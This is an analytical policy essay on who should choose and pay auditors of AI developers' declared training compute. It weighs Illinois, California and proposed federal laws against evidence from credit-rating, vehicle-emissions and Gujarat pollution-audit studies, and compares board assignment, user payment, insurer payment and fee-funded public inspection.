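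Future chips might produce records that are harder to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up, provided the system avoided counting shared work twice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead describes using trusted chips to repeat parts of the declared training and see whether the results match. Sensors would then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. Both approaches have unsolved technical problems.

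People outside the company can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance, because models trained with more compute generally do better on standard tests. If a model performs far better than expected from its declared figure, the developer may have left out some compute, but better algorithms, better data or a teacher model could explain the result just as well. The estimate can therefore justify an investigation, but it can't prove that the figure is false.

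Employees may know what the records leave out. A large training run involves many engineers, and EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are to the company. An engineer who saw a manager delete 10,000 chips from a report would recognise the fraud, but might see nothing to report if a colleague chose 38 percent over 40.

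## Whether auditors paid by AI developers would face the same pressure

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York have similar laws without that requirement, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would apply the same arrangement nationally. Both measures limit how a developer may pay, so the question is how much those limits would spare auditors the pressure that rating agencies faced.

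### What the laws say about choice and payment

Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

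The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a yearly compliance audit in wording close to that of Illinois. It would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether they manage catastrophic risk adequately and to report at least every six months. The Commerce Department would license IVOs after finding them independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations, and its IVO section does not ban fees that depend on an IVO's findings.

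California passed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, has a state agency designate IVOs, which may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but may not tie payment to the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813* (2026)). The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The second, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor (CalMatters, *AB 1405* (2026)).

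| Law | Who hires and pays | Limits on payment | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No payment by result, no financial interest in each other | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The same | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer hires; no rule on who pays | Left to regulations | The government and the developer at the same time |
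| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A developer that wants an assessment | Market rates, no payment by result | The developer |

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by December 2026. The U.S. House referred it to two committees in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

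Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

All these audits concern safety frameworks and risk management, so applying them to compute is an inference. A developer's compute figure determines whether it needs an auditor at all. A company that estimates its only large model used 0.97 × 10^26 operations falls outside the Illinois audit duty, so no auditor checks the estimate. These laws come closest to a compute audit when a company is already covered. Its framework must apply to each of its frontier models, so a careful auditor might ask whether a model the company left out really stayed below the threshold.

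### Choosing among auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks having AI developers pay their auditors repeats the mistake made with rating agencies. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that an independent verification organization (IVO) that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and that a developer shopping among IVOs will find one that does. Competition among IVOs, which their supporters expect to raise standards, would then lower them.

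Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act stops a developer from consulting several auditors and hiring one, or from changing auditors every year. Even Anthropic's proposal for mandatory evaluation has the developer hire the evaluator. Under that proposal, the evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill.

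Shopping for an auditor can lower the reported compute figure even if every auditor is honest, for the same reason that shopping inflated ratings. Suppose auditors' estimates of one training run are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true figure. The lowest of three estimates will be about 8.5 percent too low on average, so a developer that chose it would typically report a run of 1.08 × 10^26 operations as about 0.99 × 10^26.

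How much this matters depends on the distance to the threshold and how widely the auditors disagree. The table gives the chance that the certified figure is below 10^26, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| True figure (× 10^26) | One auditor, 10% spread | Lowest of three, 10% spread | One auditor, 2% spread | Lowest of three, 2% spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 42% | 81% | 16% | 41% |
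| 1.08 | 23% | 54% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.20 | 5% | 14% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.50 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A developer at 1.5 × 10^26 gains almost nothing by shopping among honest auditors and would need one willing to accept false records. At 1.08 × 10^26, shopping is worth trying if auditors' counts differ by 10 percent, but not if they differ by 2 percent. Counts should probably differ by closer to 2 percent if all auditors have the developer's logs and follow the same counting rules. Without common rules, they could differ by far more than 10 percent, because one auditor might count a teacher model's training and another might not.

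Shopping for a compute audit would also be harder than shopping for a rating. An arranger could send the same loan data to three agencies and compare their replies. A compute auditor needs access to the developer's logs, staff and perhaps the cluster, and each extra auditor adds to the risk that secrets will leak. A developer would more likely ask candidates in advance how they treat the disputed items. It might not even need to ask, because SB 813 requires each IVO to file a yearly summary of its methods with the state, and the Illinois act requires auditors to describe their methods in the audit report. These disclosures help critics spot lenient auditors, but they also help developers who are looking for one.

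The EU requires rating agencies to disclose which bonds they reviewed but were not hired to rate. The American AI laws have no similar requirement. A developer need not name an auditor that it interviewed and rejected, so outsiders would see only the one it hired.

### A fixed fee and next year's contract

The ban on payment by result removes one of the worst features of the mortgage market, where an agency generally earned its fee only if the bond sold. A compute auditor would receive the agreed fee whatever it found. But the developer hires an auditor every year, and the current one has no legal guarantee of another contract.

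Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client that would otherwise stay for four more years. If reporting an unwelcome figure raises the chance of losing that client from 10 to 60 percent, honesty costs the auditor an expected $2 million, half of the $4 million in future fees. Suppose too that being caught issuing a lenient certificate would cost the auditor $20 million in future profit. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. If this year's $1 million also depended on the result, the limit would be 15 percent. In this hypothetical case, the ban on result-dependent fees removes a third of the financial incentive to be lenient, and the rest comes from repeat business.

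Bankers' threats to take later deals to another rating agency worked in much the same way, and a rule about the fee for the current rating would not have affected them.

Developers could also reward a cooperative auditor by paying it for other work, such as consulting, without breaking the rule on audit fees. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft filed before the act passed, defines "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting contract worth five times the audit fee.

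The prospect of a job with the audited company is a further inducement. AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, and would have barred anyone who had worked for the company in the 12 months before the audit from taking part. The summary of the signed law mentions neither period. The law does keep a general rule against auditing a company when an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, so the state agency could still object to the worst cases.

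### A market with very few clients

AI auditors would have even fewer clients than the rating agencies had for mortgage bonds. The FRONTIER Act requires IVO assessments only of the largest developers, and only a handful of companies operate at that scale. If eight companies qualified and four IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income.

An auditor whose clients all paid the same fee would need at least 11 clients to comply with a rule like the SEC's 10 percent limit on revenue from one client. The whole market may have fewer than that, so a specialist AI auditor would struggle to meet such a rule without other lines of work.

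A large accounting firm could meet it easily, and would also have more to lose from a scandal because most of its income comes from other work. California exempts licensed accountants from parts of AB 1405, including some of its independence standards, if they meet certain conditions. The state's accountancy board would investigate complaints against them. But even at such a firm, a partner who runs the AI practice still depends on a few developers for promotion and pay, much as the head of a mortgage group did at a large rating agency.

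Auditors also have some power because they are scarce. Developers must hire someone, the work requires rare skills, and a developer that dismisses one auditor may not find another in time. Morrison Foerster advises companies to start looking before 2028. The FRONTIER Act also seems designed with a shortage in mind. The duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, and federal auditors would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist and what keeps others from entering the market.

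A shortage would also weaken the regulator, as one did in 2010 when the SEC gave way to the rating agencies over prospectuses. A government with only two licensed IVOs would hesitate to close one for being lenient, because half of the developers would immediately lose their auditor.

### Can anyone bend a measurement of the past?

One good reason to doubt the comparison with ratings is that a finished training run used a definite amount of compute, whereas a rating is a forecast that nobody can prove false on the day it appears. An S&P analyst could credibly defend a correlation of 40 percent, but an auditor who certifies 20,000 chips when there were 30,000 has made a false statement that can be checked against the invoices.

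Vehicle emissions tests are a useful check on this argument because a machine takes a physical measurement of the exhaust on the spot, which leaves less to opinion than a mortgage forecast does. In New York State, car owners choose and pay the private garage that tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 testing facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because regulation limited competition on price, leniency was one of the few ways a garage could attract business.

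*Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015), a study of Mexico City, describes how testers can falsify such a measurement. A technician tests a clean "donor" car and records the reading under the registration of a dirty one, so the result is false even though the machine works correctly. Technicians tend to use the same donor several times in a row, and Oliva detected the cheating from the resulting runs of suspiciously similar readings. At least 9.6 percent of the owners of old cars paid a bribe, typically about $20.

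A compute auditor could do something close to using a donor car by applying the formula correctly to a log that covers two-thirds of the chips, or to a branch of the project that omits the stage that used the most compute. Auditors can also distort results without substituting anything. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit.

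These studies show that a client can influence even a measured quantity. They are weaker evidence of how often compute auditors would cheat. A garage worker can pass a dirty car in a few minutes, with few witnesses, among thousands of similar tests. A compute audit would take weeks and involve many engineers on both sides, any of whom could later talk to a regulator. New York also had thousands of facilities competing for drivers, while there may never be more than a few compute auditors. However, cheating by compute auditors would be harder to detect statistically, because Oliva's method requires a long series of tests from each centre, and perhaps ten compute certificates a year would be too few to reveal a pattern.

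After an auditor certifies a compute figure, a regulator who suspects it is false can send someone else to recount, because the figure describes a past fact. Credit ratings were forecasts, and nobody in 2006 could have settled an argument about future mortgage defaults. Dishonest counting is therefore riskier for a compute auditor than dishonest rating was for a rating agency, provided that someone does recount and the records survive.

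It matters less for choices about what to count. If an auditor accepts a low but plausible utilisation rate, or agrees that a surviving branch was exploratory research, a second auditor might dispute that judgement without proving it dishonest. Auditors have much less room for such choices than rating agencies had when rating a CDO. The choices could still produce an error of several percent in most cases, or a larger one where the rules are vague, which is enough to move a model across a nearby threshold.

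### What a low certificate would be worth

An AAA rating informed investors as well as satisfying regulators, but a certificate that an AI model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have little value except to a regulator, because few customers choose a chatbot by its training compute. The model of ratings by Opp and colleagues predicts that a certifier would take little care when its certificates matter mainly to regulators.

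Current law limits what a developer can gain from a lower compute figure. The European Commission can impose the same duties below the threshold, and a small reduction would not help a developer far above it. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act also do not reward a developer for a favourable audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer may keep operating after a critical report, though it risks penalties for the underlying failures.

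Pressure on auditors would grow if lawmakers made more depend on the certificate. Weil worries that laws protecting certified developers from lawsuits would lead them to focus on earning that protection and care less about reducing risk in other ways. An earlier version of SB 813 would have offered such protection. The signed law only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Connecticut has approved a pilot in which certification by one of up to five IVOs would help a company in court without protecting it completely. A binding cap on training compute would make much more depend on the certificate.

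### How a false figure would come to light

Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings on mortgage bonds, but no comparable event would expose a false compute figure. A model works equally well whether or not its certificate is accurate, and even a disaster caused by the model would not reveal how many operations went into training it.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the calculation. Developers may remove trade secrets from the audit reports they publish, and the size of a model and of its training data are among the secrets they guard most closely. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish most of their concerns but would forbid them to reveal a model's architecture, cost or size, which is information the design-based formula needs. Companies have good reasons to keep it from competitors, but outsiders cannot spot a lenient calculation if it is secret, just as they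 cannot spot a lenient credit rating if it is private.

Detection would therefore depend on the government, whistleblowers or luck. The FRONTIER Act's provisions for detection are stronger than any that applied to ratings before 2008. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. IVOs and developers would have to keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years and show them to the government on demand. These provisions cover the IVOs' work on risk and do not mention compute, but a compute audit could use the same rules.

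The bill's compliance audit gives the government less information. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted version. The developer may also require the auditor to read everything on the premises without copying material or taking notes. An auditor without copies of the logs would struggle to defend a figure that the developer later disputed. IVOs would have better protection, because a developer's security rules for them must be narrow and their reports must describe any serious limit on their access.

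Sending the IVO's report to the government and the developer at the same time is a sensible rule, since a developer cannot suppress a finding that officials have already read. But the rule would not cover discussions of a draft, and most of the documented pressure on rating agencies came before they issued a rating. The bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft, and there are legitimate reasons to do so, such as correcting a misread log. If the developer points out only the errors that make the figure too high, however, the corrections will bias the final figure downward.

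The fall in house prices exposed many lenient ratings at once. Errors in compute figures would be discovered one at a time, so the others would stay hidden unless the regulator responded to a discovery by checking the auditor's earlier work.

### Who could sue, and who would be hurt

Investors who lost money on AAA bonds knew they had lost it and could try to sue. Nobody buys anything based on a compute figure, so it is hard to see who could claim damages from the auditor if the figure were false.

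The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs further by barring an injured person from suing a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct. The person would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be held liable.

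Few competent firms would accept the work without this immunity. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a claim on that scale would bankrupt a small auditing firm. But a rule that also shields careless auditors removes one of the few reasons to spend extra weeks checking an awkward number. The immunity does not cover the auditor who performs the yearly compliance audit.

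The laws' fines apply to developers. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that avoided its framework duties for two years could owe as much as $730 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. An IVO that knowingly misreports under the FRONTIER Act risks its licence, but the enforcement clause for IVO assessments sets no fine for misreporting.

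The people at risk from a dangerous model are often neither its developer nor its customers. Weil uses this difference to explain why Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products, stays reliable even though manufacturers pay for its tests. The buyer of a toaster is usually the person it would burn, so buyers want a mark they can trust and manufacturers want tests that earn that trust. A company attacked by someone else's AI system has no say in which auditor the developer hired. Bond investors were more like toaster buyers because they could demand more interest from issuers they distrusted, whereas nobody could penalize a developer in this way for a doubtful compute figure.

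The harm from one false compute figure is also less direct than the harm from a wrong AAA rating, which led someone to pay too much for a bond. If a certificate states 0.98 × 10^26 operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10^26, the developer could skip the safety framework, incident reports and audits that the law would have required, but the false figure doesn't make the model itself more dangerous. A careful developer might do much of that work anyway.

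### Licensing as an answer

Supporters of private verifiers have considered the conflict of interest. Gillian Hadfield proposes regulatory markets, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. As Weil summarises their case, private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and competition pushes them to improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigned for SB 813, praises the FRONTIER Act for the same reason. It adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

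The power to revoke an IVO's licence would go further than the SEC's powers over rating agencies, whose methods the SEC may not judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to examine an IVO's methods before licensing it, and revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had ignored. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

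Weil replies that a government would need expert staff and the independence to resist powerful companies to catch lenient verifiers, and that with both it could do much of the verifying itself. He accepts that verifiers' fear of losing their licence or reputation would encourage some rigour, but expects the developers' power to choose their verifier to outweigh that fear. He would rather have insurers do the checking, because they lose money when they are wrong.

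His reply is persuasive for the judgements that IVOs would make. Judging whether a company's precautions against a catastrophe are adequate requires a forecast, with even less data than a subprime rating had in 2005. His reply is less persuasive for compute. Officials would not need to understand a model's dangers to repeat a calculation from its chip records, and a small team of engineers could probably do it for the few models near a threshold each year.

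The case for competition also seems weaker for compute audits than for risk assessment. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess risk, so rival methods may well improve it. When auditors count operations, rival methods mainly produce different totals, which gives developers a reason to shop for a favorable auditor. A common counting rule, revised as training techniques change, would lose little useful innovation. This is not an objection to Hadfield and Ball's wider argument, because they designed their proposals for the harder problem of safety.

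*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes safeguards that could work alongside either approach: disclosure of auditors' financial relationships with developers, standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between the industry and auditing. Standard terms are the most useful of these for compute. They could, for example, fix the counting rules before the auditor sees any records and stop the developer from ending the contract because it dislikes a draft. That would address pressure during the audit, which a ban on result-based fees does not, but the developer could still hire someone else the following year.

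## Other ways to choose and pay the auditor

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier plants have had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

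### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat's existing rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings, given how little plants paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

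The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements were the back-checks.
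- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise back-checks at some of these plants too, so the researchers had independent measurements for both groups.

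Where plants hired the auditor, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Only 7 percent of the auditors' readings were above the limit, compared with 59 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

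Assigned auditors falsely reported only about 5 percent of readings as legal. They were still not perfectly honest, since 39 percent of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks. Replacing bad firms with good ones does not explain the improvement, because several firms worked under both arrangements at once and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at the plants the researchers had assigned to them.

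About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain both results, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

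Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new arrangement at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks their work, auditors might keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks do less good while plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

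The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but not at the other plants. The researchers also found tentative signs that, after a back-check at one of their clients, auditors reported more accurately at plants that had hired them. The trial provides no separate evidence on paying auditors from a central pool. It also did not test charging the plants, because the money came from funds the researchers had raised for the study.

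A market for compute audits would also be far smaller. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the trial, so an auditor that annoyed one plant had many other plants to work for. With eight AI developers and four auditors, a random draw would send an auditor back to the same developer one year in four. Checking one figure in five would mean only one or two recounts a year, too few to rank the auditors by accuracy. A regulator would need to recount most of the figures, which it could do because there would be so few.

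A small audit market might have an advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A compute auditor would probably need to put similar effort into learning how a developer records its training runs.

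A recount of training compute should also be more conclusive than a pollution back-check, because the total for a finished training run doesn't change. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings ten days apart can differ.

The table sketches four ways to stop a developer from both choosing and paying its auditor, and how each might work for a compute figure.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the measurement | What follows a wrong figure |
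|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a board | The board, by lot | The developer, at a set fee | A second auditor chosen by the board | Fewer assignments, or removal from the list |
| Payment by users | The government, as the main user | Taxpayers | Another contractor or government staff | The government drops the auditor |
| Payment by an insurer | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, when it renews the policy | A higher premium or loss of cover |
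| Public inspection | A public body sends its own staff | Developers, through a compulsory fee | A university or other outside laboratory | A corrected figure and a review of the inspectors' other work |

### Assignment by a board

In May 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped arrangers from choosing who first rated their structured products. Its text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). An issuer would have applied to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, most of whose members would represent investors. The board would then have picked an agency by lottery, rotation or some other method, without considering the issuer's preference. The board could have given more work to agencies with better records.

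The issuer would still have paid the agency, but only a "reasonable fee". Under this system, a bank unhappy with a strict rating could not have punished the agency by taking its next deal elsewhere.

The amendment had a large gap, because issuers could still have bought additional ratings from any agency. They would have had to disclose which rating came from the agency the board chose, but an arranger could have advertised a lenient AAA next to a stricter assigned rating. Rewarding agencies for accuracy would also have been difficult. In 2005, an agency that badly underestimated the risk of subprime mortgages could have had an excellent record, because few of its mistakes had come to light.

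Congress weakened the proposal before passing the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up a system that prevented issuers from choosing the agency for the first rating. The SEC had to use Franken's version unless it found a better one. But the section required action only as the SEC judged "necessary or appropriate", and it set no deadline for the rule.

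SEC staff delivered the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), in December, about five months late. Its title page states that the commissioners had expressed no view on its findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered assigning agencies, improving the rule that opens deal data to other agencies, and finding other ways to pay for ratings. They recommended a public discussion rather than choosing one of these options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and rating services supported assignment but most participants in the securitisation market opposed it.

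The discussion took place in May 2013. In *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, a hostile account, Dayen (2013) reports that industry speakers warned of new conflicts of interest, high costs, slow implementation and market uncertainty. The meeting produced no clear plan. The SEC never set up the system, although the instruction to do so remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*.

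The most likely reason is that Congress gave the SEC room to delay, and most of the industry wanted it to delay. But some of the objections had merit. Investors might treat a rating from an assigned agency as a government endorsement and check less themselves. To guard against this, Franken's text required a disclaimer on every assigned rating. A board could also come under pressure from the industry it served, even if investors held a majority.

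Rating shopping continued in the meantime. Dayen quotes a 2013 Bloomberg report that Fitch was not rating a deal backed by a Manhattan skyscraper after saying investors needed more protection. Moody's and KBRA gave the bonds their top grades. KBRA's founder accused the largest agencies of "selling themselves out" at the SEC's meeting, but his own firm had accepted terms on this deal that Fitch found too weak.

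Assignment suits compute audits better than credit ratings. A board could judge an auditor by a recount within weeks, whereas judging a rating agency could mean waiting years to see whether mortgages defaulted. The board could also close the gap in Franken's amendment by accepting only the assigned auditor's certificate. A developer might still hire a second auditor to dispute the result, but it could not submit the second auditor's figure instead.

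The main difficulty for a compute board would be the shortage of auditors. If one of four auditors had recently consulted for the developer and another had no staff available, the board would have only two to choose from. Developers would also object to showing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. That objection is reasonable if the auditor also works for a competitor, but an unlimited right to refuse auditors would let developers choose their own again. The board could let developers object on stated grounds and rule on each objection itself.

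### Payment by users

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but photocopying made it easy to read them without paying. In its 2011 request for comments, the SEC described a "User-Pay Model" that would require anyone who held a rated security, or used a rating in a contract, to pay the agency. The auditors who already checked the users' accounts would make sure they had paid.

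This would stop free-riding, but a user can also want an inaccurate rating. In *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs), the finance professor Nima Fazeli summarises his study of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. Because of the capital rules, insurers want bonds that pay high interest and have a good rating. He found that Egan-Jones rated higher-yielding bonds more favourably, especially the kinds insurers usually buy.

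The same pattern appeared when he compared Egan-Jones with Moody's on bonds that both had rated, and it was stronger where a better rating could reduce the capital an insurer had to hold. Regulatory relief is a more convincing explanation than a sincere belief at Egan-Jones that some of these bonds were safer than the market thought, because an honest difference of opinion would not obviously be larger near the boundaries in the capital rules.

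Issuer payment can still do harm. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

China is trying a mixture of the two arrangements. Caixin Global's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* reports that leading agencies with about 70 percent of the market are testing paid access to full rating reports while keeping short summaries free. Regulators have encouraged investor payment since 2021, after companies with top ratings defaulted.

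In early 2025, 96 percent of issuers of non-financial corporate debt had ratings of AA or higher, so there is a problem to fix. But the pilot is a poor test of what would happen if only investors paid, because the agencies have not settled their prices and issuers will keep paying for ratings. An agency could sell investors a careful report and still give the issuer a generous rating.

For compute, the obvious user is the government, which needs the figure to decide whether a law applies. If users paid, the government would therefore hire the auditor with public money. An agency could refuse to rehire a lenient auditor, and developers would have no say in the decision. However, governments also have interests in the result. If an international agreement capped training compute, a government might prefer an auditor who found that its leading company was under the cap, and foreign governments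 would then want their own recount.

Taxpayers would also pay for a check that only a few wealthy companies make necessary. Lawmakers could reasonably ask those companies to cover the cost.

### Payment by an insurer

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people the insured developer harms. The insurer would assess the developer, either with its own specialists or by hiring an evaluator. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client to a cheaper competitor if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge AI models itself.

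Weil's evidence comes from other industries. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment, and American car insurers still fund a safety institute that rates vehicles. Insurers have also covered new technologies, including early satellites, before there was a long record of losses. These cases make his proposal plausible, but Weil acknowledges that carrying the risk is not enough to make an insurer a good verifier. The law also has to require insurance and make sure the insurer holds enough capital.

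An AI insurer could charge for compute much as workers' compensation insurers charge for payroll. An employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll, and the insurer corrects the premium when the actual payroll is known. Weil uses workers' compensation to explain how policies could keep up with changing technology, and lists training compute among the things an AI insurer could use to set its price. If a premium of $20 million rose in proportion to compute, finding another 10 percent of compute would earn the insurer $2 million. The insurer would therefore have a reason to look for missing compute, whereas an auditor paid by the developer has a reason not to.

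That incentive would be weaker near a legal threshold. A model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations is hardly more likely to cause a claim than one trained with 0.98 × 10^26. An insurer that set its premium mainly by a model's capabilities and uses would have little reason to spend money on telling the two apart, even though the law treats them differently. The developer would also choose its insurer and could pick one that accepted rough estimates. That insurer might never lose money as a result.

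Very large losses are a more serious limit. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims, and a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the expected damage. Its premium would barely reflect the disaster that most worries the law's supporters.

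Weil accepts this and limits his claim to harms that private insurers can afford to cover. For the rest, he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Government could also pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would have public officials monitor the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He argues that better security, containment and other precautions against ordinary harms would also reduce extreme ones.

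That argument is reasonable for safety measures, but it is less useful for measuring compute. Thresholds exist largely because legislators worry about rare, severe harms, which affect an insurer's profits least. The law would also need to specify what happens when a developer misreports its compute. If the insurer could refuse to pay a claim, the people the developer harmed would lose the protection the insurance was supposed to provide.

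### Public inspectors funded by fees

A public body could instead employ the engineers and charge developers for the work, as ESMA charges the rating agencies it supervises. Like ESMA, it would be independent of the companies it charges, because it would not lose a contract for reporting an unwelcome figure and would have no consulting services to sell.

Public inspection can still fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. But the regulator there was responsible for about 20,000 plants, while a compute inspector might have a dozen developers to check.

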